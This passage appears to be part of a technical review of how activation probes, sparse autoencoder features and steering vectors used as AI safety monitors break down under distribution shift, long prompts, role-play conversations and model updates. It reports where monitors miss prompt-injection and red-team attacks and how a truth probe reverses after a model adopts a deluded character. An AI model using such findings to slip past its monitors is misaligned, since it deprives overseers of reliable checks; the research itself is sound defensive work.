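Probes that average scores over tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a 50-token attack scores 2 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The attack alone averages 2. If it follows 900,000 tokens of code, the whole prompt averages −0.9998, almost the same as code alone.

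An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token, but a long prompt can still dilute the signal. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids dilution but gives harmless text many more chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe caught 99.6% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected the *rolling attention probe*, which computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

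They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score, to search through about 2,500 designs. The last column of the table is a weighted average of all the error rates in the study, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
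| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Best AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
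| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% | 3.7% |

Training on long prompts nearly eliminated the misses on long attacks, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling and AlphaEvolve probes did almost as well without any long training prompts. This suggests that activations near the attack still carried a usable signal. It also suggests that much of the long-context failure came from how the older probes combined scores, which can cause misses even when the concept's meaning hasn't changed.

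The new designs helped less with the other shifts. The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the red-team attacks. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text instead, missed a fifth of the red-team attacks. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors.

Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these runs, the rolling probe beat the averaged linear probe every time, but beat the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. Some test sets were also small. The false alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 such conversations. Rates of 4.9% and 11.5% would then correspond to three and seven false alarms.

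Combining the two kinds of detector looked promising. Sending the 8% of requests on which the rolling probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

### Changing only the training data

An experiment in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) bears directly on whether the problem in *False Sense of Security* lies in the probes or the data. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Researchers usually train injection probes to distinguish the moment when an agent reads the attack from other moments in the same conversation. In these conversations, the attack tends to come at a particular point and add text. A classifier given seven numbers about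 position and length, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A *clean twin* is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a *look-alike* has the attack's formatting but a harmless message. They also added clean conversations and unformatted attacks. The table gives the median share of cases flagged across six models, and the type of classifier is the same throughout.

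| Test case | Standard data, familiar applications | Added examples, familiar applications | Standard data, new applications | Added examples, new applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Unformatted attacks | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new data removed most of the false alarms with almost no loss of recall. A linear probe therefore does not have to rely on superficial patterns. In new applications, however, the probe missed many more of the unformatted attacks, partly because its scores were lower overall.

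The study also shows that a probe can raise many false alarms on cleaned prompts and still rank cases well. An ordinary injection probe flagged 80% of clean twins in familiar applications, but still ranked attacks above them with an AUROC of 0.87.

Adding more collections to the training data helps less reliably than adding matched examples. Fomin trained a probe on every collection except the one used for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught at most 42% and 29%. But AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, and when Fomin left both out of training, average recall on them fell from 71% to 45%.

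The best threshold also ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the collection. Shifting all scores in a collection equally does not affect its AUROC, but AUROC still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the collections that contained both classes. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing directions that identify the collection, changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

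The near-zero recall in *False Sense of Security* is therefore evidence about probes trained on one pair of collections, and the false alarms on cleaned prompts may be too. Even with varied training data, neither the threshold nor the recall measured on familiar requests can be relied on for a new kind of request.

Models can often recognize harm when asked, so another approach is to ask them before reading the probe. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, then read the activation at the end of the instruction. On Llama, this raised the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91, and recall at a 1% false positive rate from 24% to 45%. Asking for a classification into the meaningless classes "A" and "B" raised the AUROC almost as much, to 0.90, but reduced recall to 4.5%. The improvement in ranking therefore doesn't depend on mentioning malice,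 and David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

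## When the conversation or the model itself changes

The unfamiliar requests and statements in earlier tests differed from a probe's training data in wording or subject. A readout can also give a different result for exactly the same question because the preceding conversation is different or the developer has updated the model.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues studied the effect of conversation, mainly with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one to reverse its correct answer, so that "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. *Generic* questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. *Topic-relevant* questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), concern the conversation's subject.

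The researchers gave the model every question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. Logistic regression on the generic questions then produced a score φ(q, a) for how factual the answer a to the question q looked. They summarized a set of questions by its *margin*,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. A negative margin means that false answers outscore true ones overall. Threshold drift can't cause this, because a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. Neither can a bias toward the word "Yes". If every "Yes" scored 1 point too high, half of the differences would rise by 1 and the other half would fall by 1. But because the margin is a sum, a few questions with large differences can outweigh the rest.

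The "opposite day" conversation has three exchanges. The user first asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two scripted examples follow, including the answer that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on held-out science questions shrank after the request and turned negative after the examples. A direction for "ethical" reversed in the same way. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

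The score may have tracked the answer expected in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues addressed this by adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by the facts, and refitting the direction. A score that tracked only the expected answer would rank all of these added examples the wrong way round.

### Conversations that reverse the refitted score

They then replayed two longer conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was a published discussion with another model about that model's consciousness. The other was a role-play in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

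The refitted score stayed roughly stable on generic questions, but its margin on topic-relevant questions became negative in both conversations. The model's own answers changed similarly. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
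| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer evidence because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers also drifted toward "non-factual", so an operator would have faced both threshold drift and a reversed ranking.

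The reversal appeared at about the depth where factuality first became readable, roughly a third of the way through the model, and continued through the later layers, so it isn't an artifact of choosing a particular layer. It also occurs without labelled training data. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, did even worse, often scoring below chance on generic questions after a long conversation.

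### A new meaning, or truth for the speaker?

These results could mean that the direction represents factual truth at first and something else as the conversation goes on. They could also mean that it always represented "true according to the speaker the model is playing". With no earlier conversation, that speaker is a well-informed assistant, so its beliefs match the facts on the training questions.

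Adding opposite-day examples to the training data doesn't distinguish between these readings, because someone playing the game says that the Earth is larger than the sun without believing it. A direction for the speaker's beliefs would therefore rank those examples correctly but still reverse once the speaker sincerely claims to be a god.

The stability of the generic questions fits the speaker reading well, because a character who believes in chakras can still hold ordinary views about sound in a vacuum. If the direction had taken on a new meaning, we would expect the generic questions to be affected too, unless the change was confined to one topic.

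A sharper test comes from a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious. Gemma's score for the topic-relevant questions swung back and forth with the side it was playing. The speaker reading predicts this, whereas under the other reading the direction would have to change meaning every time the speaker changed.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. When the model wrote science fiction about a civilization inside the sun at the user's request, the margin hardly moved. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious moved it somewhat more. If the score followed whatever the preceding text asserted, the stories should have had an effect similar to that of the conversations. An author doesn't have to believe a story to tell it, so the result again fits the speaker reading.

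Whether the model had written the words itself also made little difference. When Lampinen and colleagues sent Gemma the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, the score reversed much as it had in the replay.

Two results fit the speaker reading less well. In an extra exchange at the end of the chakras conversation, the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation, and the model criticizes its earlier answers. This moved the topic-relevant margin back toward the facts, but not above zero. It also weakened the margin on generic questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A speaker who has recanted should believe the facts about chakras and has no reason to doubt those about sound. The researchers suggest that self-criticism may make the model less confident in general.

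Lampinen and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, using a direction fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer is "Yes". Adding this direction made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. If the direction meant "yes, according to this speaker", strengthening it should favour "Yes" whoever is speaking. Its effect stayed much the same throughout the consciousness conversation. The experiment used a different direction and token from the factuality score, so it doesn't directly test that score.

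Most of the controls therefore support the speaker reading, and Lampinen and colleagues also prefer a role-play account to one in which the model's beliefs change. They leave the mechanism open and note that asking a question might itself change the role. They tested only a few conversations, and the reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because small models make less use of context. On either reading, a monitor that relied on the "factual" score would accept false claims from a model that had taken on a deluded character.

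### Do a character's beliefs register as true?

If truth scores matched the speaker's beliefs, a model playing Charles Darwin should give high scores to things that Darwin wrongly believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. For each character, they compared claims now known to be false that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

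The scores come from truth probes and are scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per character, Llama-3.3-70B identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but the score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05.

Two stronger kinds of training had larger effects. *Open Character Training* trains a model on a written account of a character's voice and outlook and then on self-descriptions in that character. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that develops after a model learns from a narrow set of harmful examples. The researchers also challenged each model on a false claim by saying that many experts disagreed.

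| Training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama | Rise in truth score | False claims defended when challenged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-character fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

In the last row, the rise in score comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the defence rate covers a wider set of claims, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

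Prompting also changed the truth scores only slightly, but the changes depended on the character's beliefs. For all 15 characters, it lowered scores less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The fine-tuned Llama's average score for the character's false beliefs was 0.43, which implies that it was already about 0.38 before fine-tuning. The probe had therefore scored these once-respectable errors as partly true from the start, perhaps because they resemble statements that people have often made in earnest.

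This effect is much weaker than the full reversals in Gemma, possibly because Gemma argued for the disputed claims over several turns, whereas a system prompt only describes the character. The models and topics also differ. Running both designs on one model would help show which difference matters.

### An old probe on an updated model

Emergent misalignment also changed the geometry that probes rely on. At one layer of Llama, truth probes fitted before and after the training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each retrained model, but the old probe showed a rise at least as large.

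A developer who replaces a model would like to reuse the old model's probes. The harmfulness probes that Tsatsos transferred to chat and reasoning successors kept almost the same AUROC, even though the harmfulness direction had rotated. The reasoning models came from *distillation*, here training on 800,000 samples that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, helped produce.

Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation they turned about as much as the harmfulness direction did, so the turn wasn't specific to harmfulness. The size of the turn also didn't predict the change in AUROC. A new probe fitted to the successor did better than the old one in all eight cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.033.

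The threshold held up less well than the ranking. The unchanged probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. A developer who checked only AUROC would conclude that the probes had transferred, even though users would see many more false alarms.

The evidence also has limits. With 450 training prompts, the intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045 AUROC, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow. The study gave the chat models raw text without their usual conversation format. It also left out models trained only by reinforcement learning, because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's.

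High cosine similarity between activations is only weak evidence that a probe will still give the same result. Suppose an activation changes from (100, 1) to (100, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.9998, but a probe that uses only the sign of the second number gives the opposite result.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast in a real model. Four copies of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 each learned one task from examples: logical inference, maths problems, refusing harmful requests or calling software tools. Their activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with those of the original model. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. At a late layer, the similarity between the resulting features fell to 0.557 for logical inference and 0.707 for refusals.

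The drop does not necessarily mean that the features changed meaning. The autoencoder sets a feature to zero when its value falls below a threshold, so a small shift in an activation may turn many weak features on or off. Chopra did not test probes or report how much the features vary when a prompt is reworded. The drop does show that comparing raw activations can miss changes that a readout would detect.

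### Moved or lost?

When an old probe fails on an updated model, the concept may have moved to another part of activation space, or the model may no longer represent it at that layer. Suppose further training turns every activation h into h′ = Ah + c. If A is reversible, researchers can run both models on the same unlabelled text and fit a map that takes h′ back to h. The old probe then works on the mapped activations:

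s = w·(Mh′ + d) + b, with Mh′ + d ≈ h.

If A instead shrinks the concept's direction to zero, positive and negative examples map to the same points, and neither another map nor a new probe can separate them.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* contains an example of each. Within 1,500 steps of continued training, the accuracy of the frozen probes described earlier fell close to chance. A map of this kind restored it, but full recovery required stretching or squeezing the space in 16 to 64 dimensions as well as rotating it. In another experiment, training pulled each activation toward a version of it that a second network had rebuilt from a text description. Newly fitted probes lost accuracy too, so the information itself had gone. The model still predicted text as well as before, so measuring its ordinary performance would not have revealed the loss.

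These models were small, but the paper cites a report by Duan of the same drift and repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. It isn't clear why these probes failed when Tsatsos's kept working, because both the models and the training differ. The failure in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* was simpler, because the scores of harmful and benign completions both fell but stayed separable.

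### Features named after the fact

The probes discussed so far were fitted to labels chosen in advance. A neuron or sparse autoencoder feature usually gets its name after training, when someone looks at the inputs that activate it most and describes what they share. The description therefore depends on which inputs were available.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an earlier language model. They found that the sentences that most activated a given neuron seemed to share a simple pattern within one dataset, but the neuron's top sentences in another dataset shared a different pattern.

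A neuron can appear to change meaning between datasets even when the neuron itself stays the same. Suppose its output is the sum of two quantities, how much a sentence is about dates and how much it is about law. In a collection of diaries, which contain little law, the sentences that activate it most will all be about dates. In a collection of contracts that all mention dates equally often, they will be those with the most legal content. The label "dates" fits the diaries and "law" fits the contracts, but the neuron's output depends on both.

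*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. In the basic kind of sparse autoencoder, a feature is active wherever w·h + b > 0, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This region is unbounded, and a dataset X covers only part of it. A feature *separates* a concept C if, within X, it is active on exactly the members of C. It *approximates* C if it also matches C across the whole space. Researchers can check separation with examples, but a feature that passes may still be active in large regions that contain no tested data. Requiring several features to be active together narrows the region, but can't fully separate a concept whose members surround examples of something else.

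Some feature names in Chopra's results may be too narrow. Among the features that fine-tuning disturbed most at the late layer, those named for computer code formed the largest group for both maths and logical inference, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, but these features may instead respond to some structure that code shares with other text. The counts are small, at 5 of 20 features for maths and 4 of 10 for inference.

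### Sparse features on reworded and unfamiliar text

A feature named for a topic should respond similarly when someone presents the same request differently. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) changed 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, wrapping them in a format, or making small edits to words and punctuation. Across 27 autoencoders for eight language models, added context and wrappers always changed the features more than small edits did.

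The changes were also systematic, so averaging over a few rewordings would not remove them. Mei and Ma selected features that moved strongly in the same direction on several versions of a prompt, then tested them on held-out versions. The features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features from the same pool.

To see whether this matters for monitoring, they trained linear classifiers on the features to recognize unsafe prompts and then froze them. A linear score changes by exactly

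Σ w_f × (change in feature f),

so they could calculate each feature's share. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.1 that rises by 5 adds 0.5 to the score, while a feature with a weight of 2 that rises by 0.05 adds only 0.1. Inspecting the largest weights can therefore miss the features that cause an error. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features selected for their consistent movement contributed 0.370 on average, compared with 0.022 for other features with similar weights. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 0.240 and 0.022.

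These features may have kept their meaning. One that responds to a format wrapper may always have done so. But the wrapper doesn't change whether the request is safe, so any effect it has on the safety score is an error.

The text itself can also be unfamiliar. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, examined web pages written after a model's training, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false answers. An autoencoder rebuilds activations from a fixed *dictionary* of directions. On new text, the main directions along which the activations lie turn away from those the dictionary covers best. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch as

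Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖,

where each Π projects activations onto the main directions of the new text or of the dictionary. They prove that the avoidable loss from projecting activations onto the dictionary's directions lies between two multiples of Δ².

Their remedy rotates the dictionary toward the new directions and then refits it. This takes about 2,000 unlabelled activations and less than three seconds for the two smaller models. On the prompts that provoke false answers, they removed the 32 strongest features and measured the effect on GPT-2's output. In a *transcoder*, a relative of the autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input, the measured effect rose from 0.74 with the old dictionary to 0.96 with the new one. Rotation alone closed the gap Δ completely but lowered the measured effect to 0.44, so a small Δ doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

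The method leaves every feature's activity unchanged and changes only the direction each feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. A feature named "nationality" that activates on the wrong text will still do so after the repair. Lim and colleagues also caution that keeping the activity fixed doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning or causal effect.

### When steering carries over and when it reverses

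Steering depends on a direction having a consistent effect, but the effect can vary even without distribution shift. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors for 40 datasets on two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Each dataset contains questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a trait such as sycophancy. The steering vector is the average activation for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't.

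The researchers added λ times the vector to the activations for several values of λ, and measured the model's preference for the answer that matches the trait as a difference between two logits. *Steerability* is the slope of this preference against λ. If increasing λ by 1 raises the preference by 1.0 on one question and lowers it by 0.6 on another, the average steerability is 0.2, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on the second question. In several datasets, this reversal occurred on almost half of the questions.

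Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the trait was "A", and others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the positions in the training data. Balancing can stop a vector from pointing toward the letter "A", but it doesn't ensure that the vector works equally well for both letters.

Tan and colleagues then tested the vectors on prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Traits that were easy to steer under the original prompts generally remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Average effects were somewhat weaker under the new prompts, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but this relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in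 behaviour and the success of transfer. This is a problem for steering, which is often used to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

The results depended more on the dataset than on the model, so the explanation may lie in the examples used to build each vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined these examples for 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B. Each steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired answers. Vectors worked more reliably when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

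For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so that average leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers in either pair.

Reliability was also higher when the two kinds of answer were further apart along the vector, relative to their spread. A developer can compute both measures from the training activations before steering the model. Braun tested the measures on one standard form of prompt, so they may predict reliability less well in a new setting. Braun also built vectors from seven styles of training prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered the model about equally well.

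## Detecting that a readout has changed meaning

A readout can stop tracking its concept on new inputs, in a new conversation or in a new model, often with no drop in its confidence. How well a developer can detect this depends mainly on whether labels are available for the new data.

### Testing the old probe and a new one

If a sample of the new data has been labelled, the most direct test is to score the frozen probe on it, with its old weights and threshold, then fit a new probe on part of the sample and test it on the rest. The frozen probe's score measures how well the readout works now, and the new probe's score shows whether a probe of this kind can predict the label from the activations.

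| Frozen probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | The readout still works here, though it may be following a correlate that still accompanies the concept |
| Poor ranking | Good | The activations still predict the label, but the old readout no longer follows it |
| Poor ranking | Poor | The model doesn't represent the concept at this layer and position, or the labels are too few or too unreliable |
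| Good ranking, wrong threshold | Good | Threshold drift |

If a frozen probe performs poorly on the shifted data but a newly trained one performs well, the frozen probe may have always tracked a correlate of the concept, or the model's representation may have changed. If the developer has also updated the model, running the old model on the same data helps distinguish these explanations. If the frozen probe also fails on the old model, it was already unsuited to this data before the update.

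A new probe that performs well doesn't prove that the model still represents the concept, because the probe may rely on something that only correlates with the concept in the new data. Refitting can also create differences that have little to do with the model, as it did in Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game. Across 12 pairs of system prompts that made the model deceive rivals at similar rates, the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335, compared with 0.025 for a single frozen probe. But in the harder version of the game, the frozen probe was the misleading one, so Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both.

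*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gives the clearest example of probes that still rank prompts well but whose thresholds no longer work. Shire and Kim set harmfulness probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

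A modest shift can have this effect. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases the rate from 1% to 15%.

Shire and Kim detected most of these failures without new labels. They ran stored benign prompts through the updated model and estimated the false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. Across many layers, this check caught 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the other cases. A rule based on changes in AUROC caught 1.9%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught more than this check did, but cleared only 54.3% of the other cases.

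Choosing a new threshold on benign prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target. This works only if those prompts resemble current traffic, and it doesn't guarantee that recall will return to its old level.

### Changing one property at a time

A developer who can guess which correlate might cause problems has less need for labels from the new data. They can test the readout by writing some examples that change the concept but not the correlate, and others that change the correlate but not the concept. Such examples are called *contrast sets*.

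The table gives invented average scores for two "harmful" readouts. In the training data, harmful requests contain alarming words and harmless ones don't.

| Request | Readout A | Readout B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, alarming words | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 1 | 1 |

On data like the training set, both readouts average 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. Readout A's score changes by 1 point when only the harm changes and by 3 when only the wording changes, so it mostly detects alarming words. Readout B's score changes by 4 points with harm when alarming words are present, but doesn't change when they are absent. It would look like a perfect harm detector if tested only on requests with alarming words, so a developer needs to test both harmful and harmless requests, with and without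 alarming words.

The "dishonest person" prompt that Ying and colleagues used is a contrast test of this kind, because it makes false statements the expected ones. They also cite Long and others (2025), who found that when a model was instructed to deceive, probes tracked the output it had been told to give instead of the truth.

Contrast sets can test only the correlates that someone thinks of. Editing can also introduce new differences. For example, if a language model writes only the harmless member of each pair, a probe can pass by detecting the model's style.

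### Controls and simple baselines

A *control task* checks whether a probe is flexible enough to score well by memorizing its labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed it in 2019 for probes that predict properties of words, such as part of speech. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe is 95% accurate on the real labels and 90% accurate on the random ones, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the activations encode the property. A large gap rules out memorization as the main explanation, but the probe may still be detecting something that only correlates with the property. For example, a probe trained to detect harm could show a large gap by detecting alarming words.

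Comparing a probe with a word-count baseline shows how much of the probe's score could be explained by vocabulary alone. One such baseline nearly matched the harmfulness probes on familiar data.

For bottleneck models, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a control that looks for leakage. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, and takes the ℓ weakest. It then trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true values of those concepts, and another to predict it from the model's values:

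gap = F1 from predicted concepts − F1 from true concepts.

In one of the paper's examples, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit, which helps it classify a person as male. The true value of "young" would help much less, so the gap would be positive. A gap near zero is less informative, since errors in the predicted concepts can hide leakage.

### Leaving out whole datasets

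Developers who have several labelled datasets can hold out each in turn as the new data and train on the rest, as Fomin did with collections of prompts. This *leave-one-dataset-out* testing is stricter than splitting the combined examples at random, because a random split puts other examples from each test example's dataset in the training set.

For probes that detect malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin measured an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across four models, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On the six datasets with official test splits, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower, depending on the dataset, when that dataset was left out of training.

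The repeated fits can also reveal what a probe relies on. Fomin trained probes on sparse autoencoder features and calculated a *retention* score for each feature j,

rⱼ = minimum over datasets i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the feature's weight when all the datasets are in training and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i. A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.1. Fomin classified 28% to 44% of the top features as dataset shortcuts, depending on the model. Some of these may be legitimate, since a feature that detects a rare kind of attack will also lose weight if only one dataset contains that attack.

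*Latent Undertow* (2026) ran the same test on 29 datasets. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. A small neural network averaged 0.844 within each dataset but only 0.747 when scores were pooled across datasets. Pooling compares harmful prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from another, so it penalizes a probe whose scores run higher on some datasets than on others. Fomin's 0.912 is also a pooled figure, so it may reflect both worse ranking and threshold drift.

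### Five distances from the training data

Leave-one-dataset-out tests often include training data that closely resemble the test data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) built the ProbeDrift framework to test larger shifts as well. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, nearly always on 1,800 examples. They tested the probes on four question-answering and two summarization datasets.

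Each probe's score measures how much the remaining answers improve as the least trusted ones are removed. A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 is chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions with short answers. The last column is a baseline that needs no training, the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| Training data | Small network, middle layer | Small network, last layer | Attention-based probe | Answer probability |
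| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Three summarization datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| One summarization dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The small network on middle-layer activations held up best overall, but the answer probability beat it in every setting where the training data came from elsewhere. Only one method beat the answer probability on unfamiliar data, and that method also used the answer probability. Its advantage was 0.02, and only in the mildest setting.

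Some choices that hardly affected performance on familiar data mattered a great deal under shift. On familiar data, averaging activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 and using only the last token scored 0.57, so an ordinary test split would have given little reason to prefer averaging. When the training data came from a different task, averaging scored 0.25 and the last token scored 0.09. In that setting, linear probes fitted by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, scored 0.26, about the same as the network. Those fitted by solving directly for the best weights scored 0.05.

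The five settings aren't cleanly ordered by difficulty. Training on three summarization datasets worked better for question answering than training on one question-answering dataset, perhaps because the three were more varied. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix several kinds of difference. Most results also come from a single training run, and repeated runs varied enough that the gap between 0.32 and 0.35 isn't meaningful.

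On longer answers, the middle-layer network's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.12 or less elsewhere. Part of that drop came from the labels, which were based on an automatic measure of agreement with a reference answer. When a language model's judgments were used as labels for both training and testing, the score on one medical dataset after training on a different task rose from 0.19 to 0.46.

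Linear probes could still perform well when Stacey and colleagues fitted them separately on each dataset, so the information needed to predict correctness remained even though a frozen probe performed poorly.

They recommend comparing any new probe with the answer probability and with a small network on middle-layer activations. They also recommend testing the probe on both near and far shifts, using existing test sets and both short and long answers, and they ask researchers to publish more failures. Of the earlier papers they reviewed, 54% tested only one type of shift, and no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets.

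### Comparing the directions of two probes

If a probe fitted on one domain fails on another, its direction may differ from that of a probe fitted on the second domain. The usual measure of this difference, cosine similarity, can mislead because it counts all the numbers in an activation equally, including those that barely vary. Ying and colleagues instead use *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

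where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

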